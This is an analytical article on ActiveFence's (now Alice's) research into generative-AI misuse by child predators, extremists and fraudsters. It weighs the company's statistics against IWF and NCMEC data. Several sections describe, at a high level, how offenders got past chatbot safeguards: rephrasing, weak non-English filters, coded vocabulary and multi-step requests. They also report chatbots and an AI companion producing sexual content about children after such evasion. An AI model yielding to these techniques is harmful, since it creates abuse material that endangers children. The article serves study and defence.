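# ActiveFence's research on the abuse of generative AI by extremists and child predators

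## What is ActiveFence, and how does it study the misuse of AI?

ActiveFence, which changed its name to Alice in January 2026, has headquarters in New York and Tel Aviv. It sells safety services to online platforms and, since 2023, to developers of AI models. Since April 2023 it has also published research on how child predators, terrorist and hate groups, propagandists and fraudsters use generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images, audio or video in response to a written request (a "prompt"). Journalists have repeated several of the company's figures, but it publishes much less about its methods than about the figures.

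### From online platforms to AI developers

Noam Schwartz, Iftach Orr, Alon Porat and Eyal Dykan founded ActiveFence in 2018. The company began in trust and safety, the work of protecting an online service's users from harmful content and conduct. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli AI security co Alice raises $140m*, an August 2026 report from the Israeli business daily Globes, it built systems that helped social networks detect violent content, fraud, extremist propaganda, disinformation and coordinated activity. Its staff had to track how hostile users changed their methods to get past a platform's defences. The industry calls such people "threat actors", and calls monitoring the places where they meet and publish "threat intelligence".

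After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, the company saw that it could also apply its knowledge to generative AI. Criminals were starting to use AI tools for fraud and phishing, and developers wanted a systematic way to find out how people might misuse their models. ActiveFence (2024) reported that by January 2024 it had done safety work with seven organisations that made AI applications or foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on.

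In *Why We Became Alice*, Bar (2026) explained that the company changed its name because its earlier work dealt with harm that people do to one another online, while the risk now also lies within AI systems, which have learned from the same malicious content. In the announcement, reproduced in TechIntelPro's *Alice Emerges as Safety Layer for AI and Social Platforms* (2026), the company said it had protected three billion users and seven of the ten largest foundation models "for nearly a decade". That time span can be true of the users at most, since the company turned to AI models only after ChatGPT was released.

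*The Israeli Start-up That Changed Direction and Became Anthropic's Protective Wall* (Vaizberg, 2026), a Hebrew profile published by Globes in June, reported that the company's activity and clientele had both changed. *After the Turnaround and the Change of Name, the Start-up Raising $140 Million* (Vaizberg, 2026), published in August, listed Google, Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models), Nvidia, Meta, TikTok and Amazon as clients and put annual recurring revenue close to $100 million. A company fact sheet, Alice's *AI Security Reference*, adds the model developers Cohere and Black Forest Labs. Alice has about 400 employees, most of them in Israel. Schwartz told Bloomberg that the August funding round valued the company at close to $1 billion, but Israeli outlets reported $700 million to $800 million, as Dina (2026) noted in *Schwartz: 'There are infinite ways to break an AI'*.

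### Safeguards, red teaming and hash matching

Developers build safeguards into their models, using training, filters and rules meant to prevent harmful output. Red teaming means deliberately attacking those safeguards. Testers write requests that the model should refuse, record which ones it answers, and give the results to the developer, who can then fix the faults. AI developers hire Alice to do this before they release a model.

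Much of the research concerns child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images, video or other content that depicts the sexual abuse of children. AI-generated CSAM is CSAM made or altered with generative AI, whether or not it shows a real child. Britain, Australia and Canada criminalize sexual depictions of minors even when no real child is shown.

Platforms have long relied on hash matching to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Software makes a short digital fingerprint of each file that investigators have already identified, stores it in a database, and checks every new upload against the database. This works well for old files that keep circulating, but it misses newly generated images because nobody has fingerprinted them yet. To catch these, platforms need some other warning of what offenders are making and how, which threat-intelligence companies offer to provide.

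### How the analysts work

ActiveFence's first article on AI misuse, *How Predators Are Abusing GenAI* (18 April 2023), gives the plainest account of the company's method. Paltieli and Freud (2023) wrote that the company monitors communities of threat actors on hidden forums and in instant-messaging groups. Many of the child-predator forums had newly opened sections about AI, where members asked one another for advice, tested commercial AI services for weaknesses, and posted examples of what they had produced. The analysts read these exchanges, identified the weaknesses members were exploiting, and reported the pattern. Paltieli, then the company's senior child safety researcher, kept the article "purposefully high-level" to avoid giving techniques to people who might use them.

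Some of these forums are on the dark web, which people can reach only with anonymising software. In the press release for its first general report, ActiveFence (2023) claimed "far-reaching access" to threat actors there and on the open web, and expertise in more than 100 languages. The company uses what its analysts collect in both its published research and its products. The material also goes into a proprietary dataset called Rabbit Hole, which the company says contains billions of real examples of harmful and manipulative content. ActiveFence's researchers draw on this dataset when they attack a client's model.

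More recent work includes some details of sampling. *How Threat Intelligence Can be Leveraged for Youth AI Safety* (Chernyak, 2026) describes the company's monitoring of 764 and the wider "Com" for coercion and grooming. Many participants in these overlapping online networks are themselves minors. For one finding, analysts randomly sampled more than a thousand messages from the networks' encrypted groups.

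The company's public summaries don't state how many forums its analysts watch, how they get in, or what criteria they use to decide that an image is AI-made. According to BNN Bloomberg (2023), when a Bloomberg reporter asked about a count of posts on one child-predator forum, a company representative declined to name the forum, citing safety. The refusal is reasonable, since the name would direct offenders to the forum and warn its administrators, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the count.

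### The publications

The main pieces on AI misuse run from short blog posts to longer reports that the company sends out through a download form.

- April 2023: Paltieli and Freud on child predators' early trials of generative AI.
- May 2023: *Generative AI: The New Attack Vector for Trust and Safety*, the general report, on child abuse, fraud, disinformation and extremism.
- 2023: *Child Predator Abuse of Generative AI*, which the World Childhood Foundation, a Swedish charity, describes in its research library as an "initial assessment" that offers a "sample" of trends.
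- October 2023: *The GenAI Surge in NCII Production*, on AI-made sexual images of real people who have not consented ("non-consensual intimate imagery").
- January 2024: ActiveFence's forecast of the year's main risks from generative AI.
- June 2024: *The Dark Symphony*, on AI music in the service of hate, terrorism and misinformation.
- April 2025: ActiveFence's report on the media arms of foreign terrorist organisations and their use of image generators.
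- May 2025: Marzuk and Green (2025), in *AI Through the Lens of ISIS*, on a guide to AI tools for supporters of Islamic State.
- June 2025: *Synthetic Lies Real Victims*, on generative AI in human exploitation.
- September 2025: Marzuk and Green (2025), in *How ISIS is Adopting AI Vol. 2*, on later output from the guide's publisher.
- 2025 or earlier: *AI Model Safety: Emerging Threats Assessment*, on how AI models respond to risky prompts.
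- February 2026: Chernyak on what the monitoring of harmful networks can reveal about young people's use of AI.
- June 2026: Alice (2026) on AI-made videos that celebrate the perpetrators of terrorist attacks.
- Undated, under the new name: *Beneath the Surface*, on 100 "nudification" websites, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes.
- November 2026: Alice's ViSAFE Bench, a safety test of 14 image-generation models.

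### What an outsider can check

These publications combine analysts' observations of threat actors, counts of content, and the company's own tests of AI models. The January 2024 forecast includes all three in a single list. It reports that ActiveFence had identified child predators using voice cloning, that the number of producers of AI-generated CSAM across dark-web predator communities had risen 335%, and that the company's testing had extracted personal information about social-media users from models that accept several kinds of input. Each claim needs a different kind of checking, and a reader who treats the list as one body of findings will trust some of it too much.

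Observed conduct is the strongest of the three when the analysts name what they saw, because outsiders can then check it. Marzuk and Green gave the title, date and publisher of the Islamic State guide, *A Guide to AI Tools and Their Dangers*, which the Qimam Electronic Foundation published in English and Arabic on 15 April 2025. Researchers at the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) also found the guide and recorded its month, but they described the publisher differently. Marzuk and Green called it one of Islamic State's most prominent media arms, whereas GNET called it a "non-institutional media house", which would make the guide more the work of supporters than of the organisation.

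University researchers cannot check the findings about child-predator forums in this way, because ActiveFence does not identify the forums and possessing the material is a crime. Readers have only the analysts' word that the new forum sections existed and that members traded advice in them. This is fairly easy to believe, since the claim is only that some offenders did this, and a few honest observations are enough to support it.

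Readers have to take more on trust when ActiveFence reports counts. A percentage rise means little unless they know the starting number, where the analysts looked, the period covered, and whether the analysts looked equally hard in both periods. ActiveFence's best-known figure is a 172% increase in the first quarter of 2023 in the volume of shared CSAM made with generative AI. Of these details, the press release gave only the quarter. When Bloomberg asked about one forum, it learned that the base was 25 posts over the last four months of 2022. With a base that small, a few active members can produce a large percentage increase.

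ActiveFence has sometimes described its samples better. *Beneath the Surface* is based on an analysis of 100 websites, so readers at least know the sample size. Chernyak's article describes its sample only in part. It reports that 93.1% of the references to victims appeared to concern minors, but gives neither the number of references nor the signs by which the analysts judged age. By comparison, Anthropic's report on the criminal use of its Claude models for hacking is based on 832 accounts that the company banned for breaking its rules on cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Outsiders cannot inspect those accounts either, but they know how many there were, what period they cover, and why Anthropic picked them.

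Tests of AI models are, in principle, the easiest evidence to check, because anyone with the same model and prompts can repeat them. This was impossible with the 2023 material because ActiveFence referred only to "a major generative AI platform" and withheld the prompts. The press release describes a chatbot that refused to write a sexual story about children, then wrote one after a slight change to the request. It is unclear whether the request came from an analyst, which would show that the safeguard could fail, or from an offender, which would show that someone had already got past it.

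ActiveFence's later tests produced clearer numbers. For ViSAFE Bench, the company sent 1,510 adversarial prompts to the 14 image models, and half of all the outputs were unsafe. The testers chose prompts to cause failures, so this rate cannot be used to estimate how much harmful imagery ordinary users, or even offenders, make.

Forum evidence has another weakness that better record-keeping would not fix. Check Point Research observed in its *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) that most of the cybercriminal activity analysts can see in forums comes from fairly unsophisticated users of AI, while more capable ones leave far fewer traces there. The same is probably true of other offenders. People who ask for help in a forum are those who need it, so their posts may understate what skilled offenders do even as they overstate how common the activity is.

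### The commercial interest

ActiveFence sells protection against the dangers that it reports. In a press release of 18 May 2023, it presented findings on child abuse, disinformation and extremism, then announced six services for AI companies: moderation of prompts, filtering of outputs, safety testing of training data, red teaming, reports on dark-web threats, and a platform to manage it all. Alice (2023) still lists these services on its website. They closely match the findings; for example, the company reported that predators rephrase their prompts to evade safeguards, and a few paragraphs later it advertised a tool to moderate prompts. Its September 2025 article on Islamic State likewise ends with an invitation to talk to the company's experts.

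This gives the company a reason to prefer alarming figures, and to publish a percentage where the raw number would look small, though it doesn't make the findings false. The copy of the April 2023 article now on Alice's website also includes marketing sentences that are absent from an earlier copy. They say that the intelligence feeds "AI content detection systems" and makes the detection of unsafe content effective. The article is still dated 18 April 2023, so anyone who quotes the current version may be quoting later marketing as early research.

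There is a good reply in the company's defence. Its analysts have watched these communities in many languages since 2018, and most academics lack both the access and the money to do the same. Clients fund that access. They also provide some check on the company's warnings, because a platform that receives one can search its own records for the behaviour described, and will drop the vendor if it keeps finding nothing. Schwartz made a related argument in August 2026, saying that the company's teams had for years been "embedded with the world's leading platforms and AI labs".

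This is persuasive about the intelligence that clients buy, but much less so about the published statistics, since a client that tests a warning against its own records doesn't need to know whether a 172% rise began from 25 posts or 25,000. The client relationships also limit what the public can learn. Schwartz would not tell Bloomberg which models Alice tests, citing confidentiality, as Dina reported. The company probably knows better than almost any outside body which AI products fail most often, and many of the firms that make those products are its customers.

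## What did ActiveFence find about child predators, and do its numbers hold up?

In 2023 ActiveFence described how members of child-predator forums were using generative AI, and published percentages for how fast this was growing and how many members were interested. Later evidence supports most of the descriptions. The percentages are much less well supported, and the best known probably rests on 93 posts in a single forum.

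### What the analysts saw

Offenders used the new forum sections on AI to work together. Paltieli reported that when one member found a gap in a service's safeguards, that member told the others, who then tried variations until they had requests that worked. Some members also wrote tutorials, which ActiveFence said in its May 2023 press release raised the writer's standing in the community and encouraged others to copy the results.

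The analysts found that offenders had produced sexual stories about children and guides to abusing them, as well as generated pictures and sexualised versions of innocent photographs. In Bloomberg News' *Predators Exploit AI Tools to Depict Abuse, Prompting Warnings* (2023), Avi Jager, then the company's head of child safety, said forum users had posted "thousands" of times about how AI could help with other predatory content, including scripts for fake personas to win a child's trust. Such text is hard for outsiders to count because hash matching can't recognise a newly written script, and an offender who uses one in a private chat may never post it anywhere.

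Paltieli traced the failures of commercial AI services to three weaknesses, one of which was that a service might have strong protection in one language and poor protection in another. Paltieli wanted developers to withhold a language until they had built safeguards specifically for it. That is a demanding standard, because models learn many languages from their training data even when nobody planned it.

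Many systems also missed names and titles that circulate among offenders, though they recognised common terms. In one case a chatbot gave advice drawn from a manual well known among them. It would have refused if its developer had trained it to recognise the manual. Developers therefore need people who know this vocabulary and keep up with it.

The remaining weakness was that systems judged each request separately. Offenders could reach a forbidden result through a series of requests, even after the system refused the first one. Paltieli advised developers to assess the whole series.

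All of this advice assumes that a company controls the user's access to the model, which is often not the case. In a June 2023 article that the South African newspaper DFA reprinted, The Washington Post reported that child-safety experts believed many of the forum images came from open-source tools. People can run these tools on their own computers, where the developer cannot filter requests or close accounts. According to the World Childhood Foundation, ActiveFence's longer 2023 report on child predators did cover AI models already in circulation that could produce specific types of CSAM, but the remedies in Paltieli's article would do little against those models.

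### The 172% increase

The press release tied its first-quarter rise of 172% to no particular forum. Five days later Bloomberg published Jager's figures for one "prominent" forum. Its users had shared 68 sets of AI-generated images in the first four months of 2023, against the 25 posts of the previous four months. The percentage increase is:

(68 − 25) / 25 = 43 / 25 = 1.72, or 172%

The release and the Bloomberg article probably describe the same data, because their figures match exactly and came from the same company within a week. A coincidence is still possible.

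If the inference is right, the press release called a four-month period a quarter and made a finding about one forum sound like a finding about AI-generated CSAM in general. The word "volume" also suggests a count of images, but Jager counted sets and posts, and one set might contain far more images than another.

The whole rise amounts to 43 posts in four months, or about 11 a month, and so small a base leaves the size of the true increase uncertain. If every post were independent of the others, a rough 95% confidence interval for the increase would run from about 70% to about 330%. Posts on a forum are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

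ActiveFence's baseline also began so early that almost any later count would have looked like steep growth. It started in September 2022, the month after Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, the best-known open-source image generator, when very few people had learned to use such tools.

The figures support a more limited claim, that members of one forum shared more AI-made sets in early 2023 than in late 2022. Other organisations also saw increases. Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn, an American child-safety non-profit, told The Washington Post that her organisation had seen such images become more common each month since the autumn of 2022. But Yiota Souras, chief legal officer of the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), told Bloomberg in May 2023 that there had been no overwhelming surge yet. By June she described a sharp increase in reports over the previous few months,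 though they remained a small fraction of the total.

### The forum poll

ActiveFence's analysts also found the results of a poll on generative AI that the administrators of a closed dark-web forum had run among its members. According to the press release, the poll surveyed almost 3,000 predators. Of those who responded, 78% "have or plan to use" the technology for CSAM, and the remaining 22% said they planned to try it.

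The Washington Post, also citing Jager, instead reports that the forum had 3,000 members and that roughly 80% of *respondents* had used AI tools to make abuse images or intended to. It doesn't give the number of respondents. If nearly all 3,000 members answered, 78% would be about 2,300 people, but if only one in ten answered, it would be about 230.

The answers in the press release are also hard to interpret. Someone who had never used AI but meant to do so could have chosen either answer, so 78% can't be read as the share who had already used it. The two groups add up to 100%, which means nobody said no. That would be remarkable in a real survey of several thousand people, even in this population. Perhaps the poll offered no such answer, or someone garbled the options when summarising them. The Post's wording leaves about 20% of respondents unaccounted for, which allows for a few who were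 not interested.

Even a well-worded poll would have had a self-selection problem, because members who cared about AI had more reason to answer than members who didn't. Nobody could check whether respondents were telling the truth, and stating an intention is easier than acting on it. ActiveFence did not say whether the 68 sets came from the same forum, but if they came from one of similar size, far more people were expressing interest than were posting images.

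The poll is decent evidence that AI had caught the attention of an organised group of offenders by the spring of 2023. It doesn't measure what proportion of child predators used AI, and quoting the 78% figure as if it did would be misleading.

### What the Internet Watch Foundation counted

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit that works to remove CSAM from the internet, has legal permission to view and assess the material. Its study of a single dark-web forum, published in October 2023, gave much more detail than ActiveFence had. According to The Decoder's *Experts report alarming rise in AI-generated child pornography content*, IWF analysts found 20,254 AI-generated images posted in one month and selected 11,108 as potentially criminal, which twelve specialists then spent 87.5 hours assessing.

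They judged 2,562 images to be criminal "pseudo-photographs", meaning realistic enough to pass for photographs. Another 416 were "prohibited images", a separate category in British law that covers drawings, cartoons and other non-photographic material. Together, these 2,978 images made up 27% of those assessed and 15% of the 20,254 found. Quoting the number found instead of the number in these two categories therefore makes the problem look about seven times larger. ActiveFence published no such breakdown, so outsiders can't tell whether its 68 sets are comparable to all the images found or only to those in the two categories.

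The IWF repeated the exercise in spring 2024. In a 30-day review of a dark-web forum, it found 3,512 criminal images and videos, and the number of images was 17% higher than in the autumn, according to NBC News' *More AI-generated child sex abuse material is being posted online* (2024). That increase is about a tenth of the percentage ActiveFence reported, and it is a much better measure of growth because the analysts used a similar method both times and started with thousands of items.

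IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* records that the IWF confirmed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025. The number of videos rose more than 260-fold, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443. But the combined total rose only 14%, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, published in March 2026.

Those two facts can both be true only if the IWF recorded fewer still images in 2025. It counted 15,036 items over the two years, which leaves about 7,000 for 2024, nearly all of them stills. Subtracting the videos from the 2025 total leaves about 4,600 stills, roughly a third fewer than in 2024. The IWF's analysts think offenders may have moved from pictures to video as open-source video models became widely available in 2025. The IWF also warns that its video total depends on where its analysts look and what the public reports, so part of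 the change may come from differences in searching or reporting.

In October, IWF (2026) announced that it had found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gave the counts as 6,310 for the half-year and 4,512 for 2025. The Ukrainian site InternetUA, relaying The Guardian, noted that they cover only still images. The increase is large, but it follows a fall in 2025. The half-year count is still slightly below the total for 2024, although at this pace 2026 will easily pass it.

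These totals count only the AI-generated CSAM that one organisation found and confirmed, not how much exists. The IWF acknowledged in *Harm without limits* (2026) that AI accounts for a relatively small share of the illegal material its analysts handle.

### What the American reports count

NCMEC runs the CyberTipline, the US national system through which online companies and the public report suspected child sexual exploitation. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Readers could easily mistake this roughly 300-fold increase in reports for an equal increase in AI-generated CSAM, which would far exceed ActiveFence's 172%.

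Amazon submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after scanning data it had collected to train AI models, and they contained nothing that investigators could act on. In January 2026, Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had studied how companies fill in the reporting form, explained in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that the form has a single box marked "Generative AI". Companies tick it when a user makes an abuse image with AI, but also when they find old abuse images in training data or when a user only types a request, so the number of reports with that box ticked is not a count of AI-made images.

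Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related reports from the first half of 2025. Amazon said none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. They were apparent matches with known images of real victims, and many were false alarms because Amazon had deliberately set a loose threshold for a match. So at least 78% of the "AI" reports in that period did not concern AI-generated CSAM. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* (2025) had already made a similar half-year comparison, a rise from 6,835 reports to 440,419, without this explanation.

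The 2024 figure of 67,000 may have the same fault to a lesser degree. Pfefferkorn found that Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports of all kinds that year. If it ticked the box on every one, its reports would make up nearly half of the total.

NCMEC has since broken down the 2025 reports that did not come from Amazon:

| What the report concerned | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| CSAM found in AI training data | more than 12,000 |
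| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | more than 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a written prompt | more than 30,000 |
| Users applying AI to a CSAM file without a written prompt | more than 145,000 |
| Other exploitation involving AI, such as through chat | more than 3,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to say what it was | more than 133,000 |

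Only the 7,000 or so reports in the second row clearly involve a person who made or had AI-generated CSAM. Leaving out Amazon is therefore an improvement, but the remainder still isn't a count of such material. Childlight, a child-safety research institute, has cited more than 400,000 reports for 2025. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) rightly cautioned that reports can't be equated with victims or images, and that many don't establish what part AI played.

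NCMEC's page also gives a better number. Between January 2023 and December 2025, its staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated. The companies that submitted the files had marked only about 11,000. NCMEC's *The work never stops* reports that 61.8 million files were submitted in 2025 alone, so the labelled files are well under 1% of what the centre receives. The true share is probably higher, since staff will have mistaken some realistic fakes for photographs. IWF analysts can sometimes tell that an image is synthetic only because they recognise the child and know that the scene never took place.

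### Which warnings came true

"This is just getting started," ActiveFence's Jager told Bloomberg in May 2023, when NCMEC's own lawyer was still reporting no overwhelming surge. Jager was right. The IWF's repeat study, its recent totals and NCMEC's labelled files all point to an increase, even without the least reliable statistics.

The company was also right that offenders alter ordinary photographs. NCMEC identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. In Britain, children made 420 reports in the first half of 2026 about sexual images of themselves that they believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) notes that some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than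 AI.

ActiveFence's warning about specialised models has held up especially well. IWF analysts counted 202 models on one dark-web forum in December 2025 that offenders could use to produce abuse imagery. Some were built to reproduce the likeness of known victims. The safeguards that Paltieli discussed cover almost none of this activity.

There is less evidence about text. The IWF has found companion sites, where users chat with an invented character, that offered sexual conversations with simulated children and generated criminal images alongside the chat. Members of the public had reached some of these sites through advertisements on mainstream social media. This supports the general warning that text would matter, although in 2023 ActiveFence was mostly describing offenders who manipulated general-purpose services. Souras said in 2023 that predators appeared to be using grooming scripts,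 but no published count shows how often. NCMEC's category for chat and other uses is the smallest in its table, which could mean that the practice is rare or that companies seldom detect it.

The prediction of "unprecedented mass production" is harder to assess. Offenders can now make images much faster, but AI-generated material is still a small part of what the IWF and NCMEC handle. ActiveFence's public summaries from that spring covered images and text, whereas the largest change since then has been in video.

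### Do chatbots still fail in the same ways?

ActiveFence's later tests are relevant to each of the weaknesses that Paltieli described, but the company has published few of the results. In the benchmark relevant to language coverage, its specialists sent six language models more than 20,000 prompts in seven languages on four subjects, including child exploitation. Alice promises a comparison of the models in its public summary but gives no scores there, so readers can't tell from it whether the gaps between languages have closed. ActiveFence's *AI Model Safety* covers seven models and 33 emerging threats, but its public page only mentions "critical gaps" and offers the details as a download.

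There is a little more evidence about specialist knowledge. In 2026 Alice tested three public chatbots with messages in young teenagers' slang, some of which concealed a risk to a child. Alice's *Youth Safety in AI Program* reports that the chatbots detected obvious distress but missed coded meanings, and that all three failed to detect a child-safety risk worded as an ordinary question about the internet. The slang is children's rather than offenders', but the failure is much like the one Paltieli found in 2023. Alice describes the test as small. It used free versions that require no login, so the results may not apply to paid versions.

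The evidence on sequences of requests is poor. TechBullion's *ActiveFence Research Warns of Rising Ethical Risks* describes an ActiveFence test in which an AI companion resisted at first, then produced a sexual story about a school pupil as the conversation went on. One would expect this from a system that judges each message separately. But the article reads like promotion and omits the product's name, the date, and how many conversations the testers tried before one went wrong.

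## What did it find about extremists, propagandists and fraudsters?

The press release behind the 172% figure also covered extremism, disinformation and fraud, mostly through single examples. ActiveFence published further research on extremists, covering AI-made music in 2024 and terrorist media in 2025. Other researchers confirm that these groups were using generative AI, but the company's 2025 claim that they were "rapidly adopting" it is much more doubtful.

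### A faked reporter and a kneeling president

The May 2023 release, now on Alice's website, described an AI-generated recording that imitated a well-known British reporter. The voice called for rebellion against the government, told listeners how to get weapons and urged an attack on national infrastructure. The release doesn't name the reporter or say where or when the analysts found the recording, how many people heard it, or how the analysts knew it was AI-generated. Alice refers to "the rise of deepfake audio" on its page for the full report, but the release describes only one recording.

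Anyone could have made such a recording by then. ElevenLabs released a test version of its voice-cloning tool in January 2023 and within days acknowledged a growing number of misuse cases. According to GNET, users of the message board 4chan had made clips in which public figures seemed to read from *Mein Kampf*. ActiveFence's case is therefore believable, but the recording could have been a serious attempt at incitement or a file that a few dozen people passed around.

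The false image of Vladimir Putin kneeling before Xi Jinping is much easier to check. ActiveFence found it on Telegram and listed signs that AI had made it, including obscured faces, blurred hands and distorted furniture. Fact-checkers had found similar faults two months earlier. Radio Free Asia's *Did Putin kneel before Xi Jinping?* (2023) also reported that a Kyiv Post correspondent had reposted the image on the morning of 20 March, before the two leaders' talks that afternoon.

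The image was certainly a fake, but the claim that it had a "reach of 10 million users" is harder to assess. DW's *Fact check* (2023) put the total at over 1 million views across platforms on 23 March. The image may have spread further before ActiveFence published its figure in May, or the two may have counted different things. ActiveFence didn't define "reach", which sometimes means a potential audience. Analysts calculate that by adding up the followers of every account that shared a post, which includes people who never saw it and double-counts anyone who follows two of the accounts.

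Even if 10 million people really saw the picture, that would not mean they were all fooled, yet the release listed "fraudulent, AI-generated images that are deceiving millions" among its main findings. Many viewers probably took the picture as a joke. One Twitter user quoted by DW said that Putin's knees must be hurting, and Lajka and Marcelo (2023) reported in *That photo of Trump being tackled by police isn’t what you think* that the image "quickly became a crude meme". To measure deception, someone would have had to survey viewers, or at least sort the replies into belief, doubt and mockery.

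No one established who made the image either, so there is no evidence that the maker was a threat actor. That month Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, posted AI-made pictures of Donald Trump's arrest and clearly labelled them as such. An Instagram post then presented some of them as genuine and drew more than 79,000 likes. It probably misled some people, though Higgins had not set out to mislead anyone.

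Later research on propaganda gives a better idea of scale because it includes the total number of incidents recorded. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, reported that the European Union's diplomatic service recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025 and found AI-made or AI-altered content in 27% of them, or about 146. These figures don't measure persuasion either.

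*Cheap Tricks*, a study for the network-analysis company Graphika (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), found that AI had increased the speed and scale of influence campaigns. Researchers had expected AI to make the campaigns more sophisticated and deceptive, but the study's subtitle refers to "AI slop", slang for low-quality generated material. The study supports ActiveFence's 2023 warning about mass production much better than its claim about millions being deceived.

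### A phishing email and a fake review

The release gives two examples of fraud. In one, "exploiters" got a chatbot to write a phishing email, a message meant to trick someone into giving up passwords or money. In the other, a chatbot wrote a fake positive review of an app on a major online marketplace. ActiveFence named neither the chatbots nor the app, and didn't say how many attempts had failed.

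The examples show that the safeguards could fail, which was worth telling the developers, but not that anyone sent the email or posted the review. For a phishing campaign, a fraudster also needs addresses, a way past spam filters, usually a fake website, and a way to use what victims hand over. Fake reviews need accounts that the marketplace won't detect. AI saves the fraudster some writing, but that may have been the easiest part. Evidence of a campaign would include messages received, linked accounts or money lost.

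AI developers can sometimes supply that kind of evidence from their own records. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud users, and a Russian-speaking espionage group that used Claude to set up phishing infrastructure, send emails and watch for successful break-ins. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group targeted, and the group took mail from at least eight of them. But Anthropic wrote that its cases "aren't typical misuse", so readers can't use them to estimate how much fraud involves AI.

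ActiveFence's general warning about fraud has held up well, though its examples were limited. Its *How Scammers Are Abusing GenAI to Impersonate and Manipulate* cites a real case of impersonation, an AI-made audio message in Joe Biden's voice that discouraged people from voting in the New Hampshire primaries. Security consultant David Wells also considers fraud an area where criminals have clearly gained from AI.

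### Hateful songs

AI music generators turn a short prompt or user-supplied lyrics into a finished song with vocals. On the download page for its June 2024 report, ActiveFence wrote that people promoting hate, terror and misinformation had been "fast adopting" these tools since March. The fullest public account of the findings is TechCrunch's *People are using AI music generators to create hateful songs* (2024). ActiveFence's researchers had seen a "spike in chatter" in hate communities about making offensive songs, and guides to making them. They found songs that called for the mass murder of Jews, contained Islamic State and al-Qaeda slogans, or glorified sexual violence against women.

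Neither page includes the number of posts, songs or communities, or any indication of how much members had discussed the subject before March. The best-known generators had become popular only a few months earlier, so discussion of them was probably rising almost everywhere online. A count could have shown whether discussion rose faster among extremists.

TechCrunch tested part of the research by trying several of the workarounds on two popular generators, Suno and Udio. Suno let all of them through, and Udio blocked some. The test confirms that the filters were weak, but not that many people were exploiting them. Some of the terrorist songs relied on Arabic euphemisms that the generators missed, presumably because their Arabic filters were poor. Paltieli had warned about the same gap between languages a year earlier.

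The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, independently found similar material. Its *GAI Music Creation Tool Suno Has Been Weaponized to Promote Hate* documents songs that users shared on 4chan, Telegram and the forum Kiwi Farms, including one praising the man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Suno refused openly violent or hateful requests but often missed coded ones. The ADL called the material a "vast library" but gave no count either.

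*Melodies of Malice* (Lopes, 2024) came closer to measuring volume. On 4chan's politics board, Lopes found thousands of posts about making propaganda music, and thousands more comments and audio files. Experienced users coached beginners, and most had chatbots write the lyrics. The songs were in at least five languages. Lopes did not give an exact total or the share of the board's traffic, but the study leaves little doubt that the activity ActiveFence had noticed six months earlier was real.

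The effect of the songs is less clear. ActiveFence's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, told TechCrunch that music has an emotional force that text lacks, and cited the white-power concerts of the late 1970s and early 1980s, which gave rise to genres of racist music. Research suggests that such music strengthens bonds among committed extremists. But those concerts also brought people together in person, while many of the 4chan users said that they now listened only to extremist AI songs, some of them to songs they had made themselves. Lopes worried that this would isolate them further, a reasonable concern but a different one from mass recruitment, though some users did plan to spread their work on YouTube and TikTok.

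### Terrorist media and the Qimam guide

Alice's *Weaponizing GenAI* (17 April 2025) is the source of the "rapidly adopting" claim. It concerns foreign terrorist organisations, groups the US government has formally listed as such. According to the public summary, their media arms were using upgraded image generators to produce pictures quickly for official communications. The summary names no group, gives no number of images, and doesn't compare AI-made images with the rest of what the groups published.

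Two days earlier, the Qimam Electronic Foundation had released its guide to AI tools for supporters of Islamic State. Marzuk and Green found that it sorted existing products under five headings: language processing, machine learning, computer vision, automating routine office tasks, and health care. They called the list "scant" and noted that it lacked in-depth analysis. Yet they concluded that the guide "functions as a strategic blueprint" and showed a troubling degree of technological literacy. A short list of well-known products doesn't support such a strong conclusion.

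Much of the guide concerns the dangers AI poses to the supporters themselves. Its writers warned that AI systems collect and analyse huge amounts of personal data, which exposes users to leaks and state surveillance, and they advised readers to hide their identities and leave fewer traces online. Marzuk and Green, who reported these warnings fully, also suggested that the passages on security weaknesses might be meant to help supporters exploit those weaknesses in other people's systems. That is possible, but it is their interpretation. The warnings show more directly that Qimam was interested in AI but also distrusted it a good deal, and a supporter who took them seriously might well use commercial chatbots less.

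The article has better evidence of actual use. Marzuk and Green named four outlets that had used AI in their propaganda: Halummu in English, Al-Azaim for Central Asian audiences, and Al-Murhafat and Al-'Adiyat in Arabic. They reproduced AI-made pictures in which Al-Azaim threatened attacks in the United States. Another image accompanied an article about homemade explosives. These examples show that pro-Islamic State outlets used image generators, but not how often.

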